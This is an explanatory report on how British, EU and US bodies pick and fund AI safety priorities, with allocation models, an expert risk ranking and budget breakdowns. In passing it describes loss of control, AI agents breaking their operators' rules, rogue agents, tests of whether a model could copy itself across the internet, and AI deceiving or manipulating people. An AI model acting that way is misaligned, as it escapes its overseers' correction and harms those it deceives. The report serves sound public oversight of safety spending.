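# Publishing which AI risks guide government safety spending, and how the public and legislators can influence it

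## What governments fund in AI safety and what they could disclose

AI safety spending is the public money governments use to study the harm that AI systems can do, test systems for it and reduce it. It excludes what governments pay to build AI or buy it for their own use. Governments cannot fund work on every risk at once, so officials fund some risks, called priorities here, ahead of others. Countries differ in how much of that choice the public can see and in how much say legislators and citizens have in it.

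### What the money buys

Much government spending on AI safety pays for testing. Before a developer releases a new AI model, government scientists give it tasks that a criminal or a hostile state might want done, such as finding a flaw in software and using it to break in. They record how far the model gets and how hard it is to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff for testing and its own research, offers more than £15 million in grants to outside scientists, and has priority access to public supercomputers.

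Governments also fund standards, which set out how developers should test a system or what they should do when something goes wrong. In October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that break their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov summarised the practices in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

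It isn't always clear what counts as AI safety spending. The same month, the British government announced a laboratory with £100 million of public money, described in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will use AI to spot outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines. It counts as protection against an AI risk because it is partly a response to the concern that AI may make biological attacks easier, but a country would want most of this work even if AI posed no such danger.

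Some risks come from people who misuse AI to break into computers, commit fraud and other crimes, spread disinformation, or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Another risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. This can happen without anyone misusing the system. Ordinary use can also cause harm through biased decisions, manipulation of users, lost jobs and weaker trust in public institutions.

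Nearly all of these appear in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the plan for the institute. The department chose four areas for the first tests: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The minister's foreword mentions upheaval in the labour market, but none of the four areas includes it. So a government can publicly acknowledge a risk and still leave it out of its work plan.

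### Three public bodies

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK government, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It has no legal power over developers. A House of Commons committee found that AISI's work depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and wants a separate regulator with its own powers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In July 2026 the government announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI's directors in late 2026 are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

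The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By autumn 2026, after an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", it had been renamed again, as shown by the title of NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the page's news items still use the old abbreviation. CAISI, too, works through voluntary agreements with developers. It had no permanent director in November 2026, and two unnamed former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News'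 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024. The office supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, under the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it belongs to a regulator. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

### How the money reaches them

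The executive proposes a budget for an agency of this kind, the legislature votes on it, and the agency then divides what it receives among its projects.

In the United States, the president sends Congress a budget request, and Congress passes appropriations, the laws that provide money, usually for one year. One bill funds CAISI's parent department along with the Department of Justice, NASA and several others. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the whole bill. CAISI's allocation, which ABC News puts at $10 million a year, would be roughly one part in 8,000 of that.

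How closely Congress can control such a small sum depends on what counts as a budget item. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* covers a different bill, but it explains the committee's working rules. It defines an item as anything to which the law or the committees' reports attach a dollar amount. Each agency must file an operating plan within 45 days that shows at least the funding for every item, and it must justify any request to move money between items. These rules leave the agency fairly free to divide money within an item. If CAISI's budget is one item, its managers can divide it between work on cyberattacks and work on biological weapons without showing the split in the plan.

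Britain reaches a similar result through a different process. The Treasury sets budgets with each department, Parliament approves the department's total, and the department gives part of it to AISI. The 2023 plan left the institute free to adjust its activities within its mission. In the EU, the Commission drafts the annual budget, the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) amend and adopt it, and the Commission carries it out. The AI Office is part of the Commission, the same institution that proposes the budget.

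The money is therefore usually divided among risks at the last step, after the vote. The AI Biosecurity Lab is one exception. Ministers chose biological threats themselves when they created it, before any agency had a say in dividing the £100 million, and the lab's name shows that choice. The name and single budget of a general-purpose institute don't show which risks the money is for.

### Five levels of disclosure

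The public cannot see the choices that managers make inside an agency unless somebody publishes them. A government can disclose only the list of risks it funds work on, or it can go further by adding, in order, its reasons for choosing them, their ranking, the money for each, and the underlying assessments. AI-assisted cyberattack, in which an AI system finds the weak spot, writes the malicious code or runs the break-in, is a convenient example because all three bodies have reason to care about it.

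An outsider can check from the lists alone that both the American and the British lists include cyberattacks. NIST names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks for CAISI to concentrate on, and AISI names cyber misuse among its research areas. Gaps are much harder to interpret, because both bodies offer their lists only as examples. AISI's examples omit biological and chemical weapons, which the 2023 plan put in the first area for testing. NIST's omit loss of control, though CAISI helped to write the October practices on agents that break their operators' rules. These omissions probably don't mean that either government decided not to fund the work.

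If a government publishes its reasons for funding work on a risk, people can dispute them. Suppose it says that it funds work on cyberattacks because AI is getting better at them so fast. ITPro reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that, by AISI's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five. Another laboratory can run similar tests and see whether it gets a similar rate. A critic can also accept the rate but argue that it doesn't justify the funding, because banks and software companies already have a strong incentive to pay for their own defence. The 2023 plan included a different kind of reason, that only governments can run tests that require very sensitive national security knowledge. This reason seems to favour work on nuclear weapons over work on online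 fraud, however fast fraud is growing.

The ranking shows which risks the government considers most important, for example whether cyberattack comes ahead of biological weapons or behind loss of control. A numbered list isn't necessarily a ranking. The 2023 plan numbered its four areas, with misuse first and loss of control last, but attached no meaning to the order. Outsiders can check a real ranking against the stated reasons. If the government says speed of growth matters most, they can check whether the fastest-growing risk comes first. They can also see whether the order changes when the evidence does. ITPro reported that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined. If cyberattack stayed in the same place after that, a member of parliament could fairly ask why.

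Figures for each risk let an outsider check whether spending follows the ranking. Britain's October 2026 package gave some of this information. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes and an additional £120 million for AISI. The first sum is plainly for cyberattack, but the breakdown doesn't show how much of the second is. When the government announced the money, it spoke of "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the last phrase could cover almost anything AISI does. Even complete figures would need careful reading, because a top-ranked risk may be cheap to work on. A government can also publish figures without having ranked the risks, so the levels need not come in order.

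The last category is the underlying assessments, the official judgments of how likely and how harmful each danger is. For cyberattacks, these might cover which hostile states use AI and how well, how unreleased models performed in secret tests, and which hospitals or power networks have weak defences. An outside expert with this information could redo the government's estimate from the start. Without it, the expert can only check whether the reasons, ranking and spending are consistent with one another, and they could be consistent even if the estimate was badly wrong. But publishing the assessments would also show attackers which targets are vulnerable.

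### Priorities, test results and threat assessments

A government could publish its priorities, its test results on particular models, and its threat assessments, and people arguing about openness often conflate the three. The first four levels of disclosure all concern priorities, which are decisions about what to work on, why, in what order and with how much money.

Test results describe what a named model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On cyber tasks, they performed about as well as the best closed models (those that developers keep on their own computers) from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These results are useful, but they don't show whether AISI considers cyberattack more pressing than manipulation, or what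 it spends on either.

Publishing test results is also difficult because AISI sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. Britain's AI minister mentioned Google's Gemini 4 Argon when announcing a new round of tests in October 2026 but did not specify every model under test, as The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, ABC News found, but it still produces guidance. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", broadly the extra help that a person gets from using AI. Even an agency that publishes many model reports can do so without disclosing its priorities.

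A threat assessment is a judgment about attackers and defences as well as models. It often draws on secret intelligence or unpublished tests, and few people want all of it published. Some parts are published, such as AISI's doubling times.

In principle, tests inform the assessment of a threat, and the assessment informs the spending priority. But officials can publish the priority without the test results or threat assessment behind it. For example, a minister could announce that a third of AISI's budget will go to cyberattack risks without revealing which power network is easiest to break into. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the Commons committee held that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and that AISI's role is to supply the evidence. On that view, the priority is partly a political judgment, which voters can assess without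 seeing the intelligence.

Most of the dispute is about whether the reasons for keeping threat assessments secret also apply to priorities. They might if a priority reveals the assessment behind it. For example, if a government moved one kind of cyberattack from fifth place to first within a year and gave no public reason, a foreign intelligence service could guess that the government had learned something, and perhaps what it had learned. A list as broad as "cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control" would reveal very little. The case for secrecy therefore depends largely on how detailed the published priorities are and how often they change.

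## How AI risks are ranked and how a ranking becomes a budget

Officials usually start by ranking risks by expected harm, which is the probability that something happens multiplied by the damage it would do. A one-in-ten chance of losing £1 billion ranks equal to a certain loss of £100 million, because the expected harm of each is £100 million.

*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) estimates the probability and consequences of 16 hazards in the US state of Iowa. It puts the yearly chance of a severe flood at about 45% and of an earthquake at 0.75%, but the earthquake would do about $18 billion of property damage and the flood only $178 million. The earthquake therefore ranks first by expected property damage, at roughly $138 million a year against $81 million for the flood. But the flood would also destroy $249 million of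 crops, and the earthquake none. Counting crops raises the flood's expected damage to $194 million a year and puts it first. Both rankings are correct for the harms they include, so someone has to decide which harms count before the risks can be ranked.

Officials who rank AI risks have much worse data for that decision. Akbari and MacKenzie based their probability of a severe winter storm on a count of nine such storms in 44 years. No such record exists for a catastrophic loss of control over AI or a pandemic started with AI's help, so those probabilities have to come from expert judgment.

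### Why the money should not simply follow the ranking

Even a perfect ranking of risks would be a poor guide to spending, because the worst risk may also be the one that money does least to reduce. Money should go where the next pound prevents the most harm. Hammitt made this point in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* about the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had compared the size of environmental risks with the staff and money it gave to each. Hammitt argued that ranking risks is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for deciding where the money goes. In Hammitt's example, A is the largest of three risks and C the smallest, but C is the cheapest to reduce and B the most expensive, so new money should go first to C, then to A, then to B.

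A simple formula shows how this works. Let L be the expected loss from a risk if the government spends nothing on it, x the amount it spends, and k a number for how readily money reduces the risk. Suppose that each extra million removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains, so that returns diminish. Spending x then prevents a loss of L(1 − exp(−kx)), where exp(−kx) is the share of the loss that remains. With several risks and a fixed total budget, the task is to choose the amounts x₁, x₂ and so on that maximise

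Σ Lᵢ(1 − exp(−kᵢxᵢ)).

The benefit of one more pound on a risk is Lk·exp(−kx), which starts at Lk and falls as spending rises. If another pound would do more good on cyberattacks than on fraud, the government should move money from fraud to cyberattacks until another pound would do equal good on either. At the best split, the last pound does equal good on every risk that gets money. A risk gets nothing if even its first pound would do less good than that. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, apply the same condition to policymakers who divide a budget among possible catastrophes.

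In this invented example, with all money in millions of pounds, risk A has L = 100 and k = 0.01, and risk B has L = 40 and k = 0.05. A ranks first because it is two and a half times as large. But the first million spent on A prevents a loss of about 1 (100 × 0.01), while the first million spent on B prevents about 2 (40 × 0.05). Each further million spent on B prevents less than the one before, and after about 14 million, spending more on B prevents no more than starting to spend on A would. The first 14 million or so should therefore all go to B.

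| Total budget | Best split | Loss prevented | Loss prevented if money follows L (100 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A 0, B 10 | 15.7 | 12.2 |
| 35 | A 18, B 17 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| 60 | A 38, B 22 | 58.3 | 57.9 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the top-ranked risk, A, should get nothing, half or nearly two-thirds of the money, depending on the total budget. A published ranking therefore isn't enough to judge whether a budget is sensible. A member of parliament who sees that A ranks first and gets nothing might reasonably suspect a mistake, but giving A nothing is correct when the budget is 10.

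The last column shows the result when officials split the money in proportion to expected loss. This split loses almost none of the benefit when the budget is 60, but more than a fifth when it is 10. The smaller budget is likely the more relevant case, because public bodies such as CAISI, which has about $10 million a year, have probably not used up the cheapest ways of reducing the risks they work on.

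In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) used simulations to test probability times impact and similar formulas, which many organisations use in software to score risks. Budgets based on these scores achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction that the same money could have bought. Ordering the options by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% of the maximum, except with the smallest budgets. The simulated risks were independent of one another, which favours the simple scores, so real budgets based on them could do worse.

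But k is even harder to estimate than L. If k for risk B is really 0.02, the whole budget of 10 should go to A instead, and an error of that size would be unsurprising for AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same curve for the risk of human extinction, with an added floor for the part of the risk that no spending can remove. The model requires an estimate of how much of the removable risk would disappear if a country spent a full year's GDP on it, and Jones simulates values from none of it to 99%. In most cases, the results still support spending a total of at least 1% of GDP a year, because the value of the lives at stake is so high. But dividing a budget depends on differences in k between risks, and a range that wide would let officials justify almost any division they liked.

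### When risks and projects are not separate

Governments fund projects, and one project may reduce several risks. Better security at an AI company, for example, makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Iowa model allows for this by letting each of its 52 projects lower the probability or the consequences of any number of hazards. Each project is either funded or not, and a computer looks for the affordable set that leaves the least expected harm. The projects' effects multiply, so two projects that would each halve the chance of a flood together cut it to a quarter, and the second is worth less once the state has paid for the first. When one project reduces several risks, published figures for spending on each risk would be partly an accounting convention, because the project's money can't be assigned to a single risk.

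Projects can also fail together. For example, two AISI testing projects that look independent may both fail if developers stop sharing their models. Cox (2009) showed in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that when projects' benefits are uncertain and correlated, funding from the top of a priority list until the money runs out does not necessarily fund the best set of projects.

Adding up expected losses makes less sense for risks that could end humanity, because surviving one is little use if another kills everyone. The aim is then to raise the chance of surviving all of them, which is the product of the separate chances if the risks are independent. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of one catastrophe that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another with a 40% chance. Raising the first chance from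 4% to 9% is better than raising the second from 40% to 80%, because it gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both rather than 3.2%. When the chances are already high, such as 90% and 99%, the choice matters less, because a given improvement on the more dangerous risk is worth only a tenth more than the same improvement on the other.

Elga and colleagues also asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such disasters. The participants spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The experiment did not test officials, but a budget that funds work on every risk is also the easiest to defend politically.

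Expected harm also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths the same as a thousand certain deaths. A government may reasonably fear the first more, or may care about who bears the risk. These two concerns can conflict, and no formula can choose between them for a minister. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) cites a 1980 proof by Keeney that, for independent individual risks, making people's risks more equal always makes the total number of losses less predictable, which makes a very large loss more of a worry.

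### What 272 experts ranked highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough attempt to rank AI risks against one another. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years' relevant work or three substantial research contributions. 214 of them completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

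The study used 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk within their expertise, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. Negligible harm meant at most minor injuries or losses under $10,000. Minor harm could include severe injuries but no deaths, and substantial harm meant up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses. Severe harm meant up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses, and catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or similarly large damage to things like democracy and privacy.

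The experts did this twice. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and companies continue what they already do. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
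|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system with aims of its own.

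The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%. These chances can't be added to get the overall chance of a catastrophe, because one disaster could belong to several categories or make another more likely.

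A government shouldn't give much weight to the order of the top five risks. The first and fifth are 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale, and the confidence intervals for their chances of catastrophe overlap. The order also depends on how the risks are categorized. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under either dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks, and a study that merged the two might have produced a different list. Hammitt found the same problem with environmental risks. Air pollution may rank high as a single item, but if divided into ozone, particles and carbon monoxide, some rank high and others low.

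The scale has a similar weakness, in that a risk that mainly costs money could reach the top level far more easily than one that mainly kills people. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, according to Jones, so a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion. That is a hundred times the $100 billion at which a purely financial loss became catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

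They also asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they specialised in those risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk had only about twice the support expected by chance. The concern ranking also differs from the severity ranking in places. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th in concern but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about something that the severity scale misses. Officials could justify either funding or not funding work on overreliance, depending on which ranking they cited.

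The panel may also have been too pessimistic. Its members were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Panel members rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones they worry about most, and each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

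For budgets, however, the study's biggest gap is that it did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk or what that would cost, a limit Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They collected estimates of L in the allocation rule but none of k. Yet their introduction cites an international standard, ISO 31000, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That method lost a fifth of the benefit in the small-budget example.

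Mitigation cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, and from dangerous capabilities by a little less than half. These differences between the two scenarios can't substitute for k, because the survey didn't include the cost of the mitigations and different experts may have imagined quite different policies. High risks also had more room to fall. The study can't separate these explanations, so the figures don't show where a government should spend its next £10 million.

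### How AISI says it chooses

*Our Research Agenda* lists the factors that the AI Security Institute (AISI) considers when it chooses research areas. AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

The first factor, whether a risk could do great harm, resembles L without the probability, and almost any risk on the Delphi list meets it. The second limits the choice to harms that advanced models make worse, which favours work on automated hacking over work on, say, bias in older software that screens job applicants. The third comes closest to k, because AISI should achieve more per pound where it has secret information or access that others lack. But it only compares organisations, and government might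 be the best body to work on a problem that nobody can do much about.

AISI doesn't say whether a risk has to meet all three tests, or how much each one counts. Suppose AI-assisted fraud is already common but rarely does great harm in a single case, while an AI-assisted biological attack is unlikely but could kill millions. The criteria justify work on both, but they don't settle whether fraud should get 80% of the money and biological attacks 20%, or the reverse. AISI says its list may change as it learns more about the severity and prevalence of new risks, which suggests that likelihood does matter in practice.

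The agenda describes ways of analysing individual risks but gives no method for turning the criteria into sums of money. For loss of control, AISI borrows fault tree analysis, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that starts from a failure and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for combining such maps of how harm comes about with estimates of how likely and severe each path is. Those estimates would supply L, but setting a budget would still require a judgment about what spending could change.

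AISI may have a fuller method that it keeps private, since it says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave SaferAI, a Paris-based organisation where several of the risk-modelling paper's authors work, a £63,542.92 contract to review how AISI assesses risk. DSIT's notice, *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2025), describes the work only by that title and does not show whether it covered budgets. DSIT does not appear to have published the result.

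*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of policies by adding the harm it seems likely to prevent to its public support, then subtracting its cost. Users can change the weight of each factor. For political manipulation alone, there were 31 possible actions, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. A computer searched the more than two billion combinations of these actions for high-scoring ones. It selected a few cheap, popular measures when the weights were equal, and many more, of more varied kinds, when preventing harm had more weight.

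The method is not ready to set a budget. An AI model estimates the harm prevented by imitating ordinary people's ratings, and the researchers scored most costs from 1 to 3, which is too coarse to show whether a programme needs £2 million or £20 million. But anyone using the method has to write down how much weight they give to harm, cost and public support, and AISI's published criteria do not include those weights.

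## What the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States publish

The United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States all publish lists of AI risks, with some reasons for working on them. None of the three appears to publish a ranking of AI risks or a full account of what it spends on each one. Spending figures for individual risks are scarcer than lists and reasons, and they appear in unexpected places, such as a European Union call for bids and a list of job titles in a US budget request.

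### The United Kingdom

In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists six areas of risk:

- Cyber misuse: people use AI to carry out or support cyberattacks.
- Dual-use science: AI that is good at scientific work helps someone who wants to do harm with it.
- Criminal misuse: people use AI for a range of other crimes, such as embezzlement.
- Autonomous systems: AI takes harmful actions without meaningful human oversight, which includes loss of control.
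- Societal resilience: harms emerge once AI is in wide use across the economy and society.
- Human influence: AI manipulates or deceives people.

AISI is also exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material that people make with AI.

AISI publishes much less about dual-use science than about cyberattacks or loss of control. Dual-use science seems to include chemical and biological risks, which the agenda names among the most serious that AISI studies. On cyber misuse, AISI describes more than 80 automated tests, explains how human experts then probe a model for abilities that the tests miss, and lists the studies it wants to do next. On autonomous systems, it describes 50 tasks that help to show whether a model could copy itself across the internet. On dual-use science, it gives a one-sentence definition and notes that the document will not cover the details.

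AISI says it doesn't publish everything because the work is sensitive. That is a good reason to leave out the experiments but a weaker one to leave out the size of the team, since a headcount wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. AISI doesn't give headcounts for the other five areas either, so secrecy probably isn't the main reason this one is missing.

The published reasons are general. AISI lists criteria for choosing research areas but doesn't say how much weight each carries. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, gave slightly more detail when the institute changed its name, telling the chair of the Commons science committee that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Those examples leave out loss of control and manipulation, though AISI's agenda covers both.

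The AI Security Institute (AISI) numbers its six areas but doesn't present the numbers as a ranking. Its page for grant applicants, *Our priority research areas*, covers some topics in more detail than others, mostly because AISI and its collaborators have worked on them more so far. AISI asks readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance.

**AISI's budget.** The usual figure for AISI's annual budget comes from the press and may differ from the government's accounts. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the budget at about £66 million a year and reports that the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, which presumably covers several years. Mint compares the £66 million with $10 million for CAISI, which makes AISI's budget more than six times as large even before converting pounds to dollars. The comparison depends heavily on the American figure, because CAISI's parent agency puts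 CAISI's current budget at $11 million and has asked for $27 million.

If AISI spends the extra £120 million from the October 2026 Budget over three years, its annual budget will rise by about 60%. If it spends all the money in one year, its budget for that year will nearly triple.

AISI's grants, especially through the Alignment Project, give some indication of how it divides its money. The project is a group of funders that AISI brought together to pay for research on keeping AI systems to their operators' goals. In 2025, a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the project had up to £15 million in funding (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). By March 2026 the figure was up to £27 million (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Both answers responded to questions about AI systems that escape human control, so it's fair to count the project as spending on that risk.

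The £27 million and £66 million figures don't show what share of its budget AISI spends on loss of control. The £27 million is 41% of the £66 million, but it is a maximum, it may cover more than one year, and other members of the group may be paying part of it. It also excludes the cost of AISI's own research on loss of control.

Other programmes cover several risks at once. AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million for work on problems that include misuse of AI and failures in critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. DSIT, then AISI's parent department, also planned a £19.5 million arrangement to buy research from outside suppliers. According to its notice to suppliers, the contract would not be divided into lots, so there is no published breakdown of the £19.5 million by risk.

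Neither AISI's agenda nor the two ministerial answers show how its budget or staff are divided among the six areas. Departmental accounts or replies to freedom of information requests may include this breakdown. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office will make the accounts harder to compare from year to year.

**The October 2026 Budget.** Britain publishes more about how much it spends on each risk when ministers create a programme for a particular threat. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by a technology trade association, lists most of the new funding. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports a new unit that will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

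| Threat | New money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | £165m | National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including the £100m AI Biosecurity Lab |
| Cyberattacks | £130m | First phase of a National Cyber Shield (£60m) and a centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems (£70m) |
| Rogue AI agents | £40m | National Agentic Security Unit |
| Effects on jobs and the economy | £23m | AI Economics Institute |
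| Several risks | £120m | AISI |

techUK puts the total for AI security at more than £415 million, which is the sum of the biological, cyber and AISI rows. About 71% of that goes to programmes for biological threats or cyberattacks. A member of parliament could use these figures to ask why rogue agents get a quarter as much as biological threats.

The table covers only new money, so a threat that already had a large budget could appear neglected. The categories also overlap. Professional Security reports £154 million for cyber defences, £24 million more than the two programmes in the table. techUK's highlights don't include the £40 million unit, so it may be part of a larger sum. On top of public money, the biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could be worth more than the government's own contribution.

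The government's reasons for this spending were partly economic. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argued that better protection would give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. The government also promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, in response to workers' fears of losing their jobs. None of this explains why it allocated £165 million to biological threats and £130 million to cyberattacks.

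AISI shares its findings with policymakers in the UK and US governments and with national security partners. It works with the Home Office and the police on threat models for crime, which map how a criminal might use AI and where AI adds most to what is already possible online. AISI publishes some test results and an outline of these methods, but not the full assessments.

### The European Union

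In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for help with assessing general-purpose AI models. According to the official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the contract was split into six lots, which could go to different bidders. Five were for specific risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks, which include discrimination and threats to free speech.

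The work is similar for each risk. The winning bidder holds workshops with the AI Office to map how AI could cause the harm and to set thresholds that show when a model is becoming dangerous. It then builds new tests, adapts existing public ones, and writes a standard procedure for using them. It also briefs the office regularly on new models and incidents, and does larger studies on request. The sixth lot pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents on many kinds of task.

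The figure for each lot's value comes from a forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025). SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

| Lot | Value | Share of the money for the five risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.0m | 25% |
| CBRN weapons | €1.8m | 22.5% |
| Loss of control | €1.8m | 22.5% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | 15% |
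| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2m | 15% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08m | (serves several risks) |

These values add up to €9.08 million, the total that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported when the Commission first announced the contract. A later listing on a Romanian tender site, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives €9.33 million. The Commission may have raised the value of one or more lots before the final call, so the split is approximate.

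Even so, this is the clearest breakdown of AI safety money by risk that any of the three governments has published. Outsiders can see that manipulation got a third less than loss of control and ask why. The notice says the AI Office needs contractors to help enforce the AI Act, but it doesn't explain why the Commission chose these five risks or how it set the sums.

The amount of work varies by lot and some tests are more expensive to build than others, so the sums aren't a ranking of the risks. The EU contract pays for assessments of AI models, while the British biosecurity money pays for a laboratory and work on vaccines, so the sums also aren't evidence that the EU is most worried about cyberattacks and the UK about biological threats.

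The contract is also a small part of what the AI Office does. The CBRN lot will run for three years, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), and the sociotechnical lot from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). If the other lots last as long, the whole contract costs about €3 million a year. The office almost certainly spends far more than that on salaries.

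In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. She didn't say how many worked on each risk. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds don't show which risks get the most attention, because someone trained in cybersecurity could be working on cyberattacks or testing whether a model can escape its operators' control.

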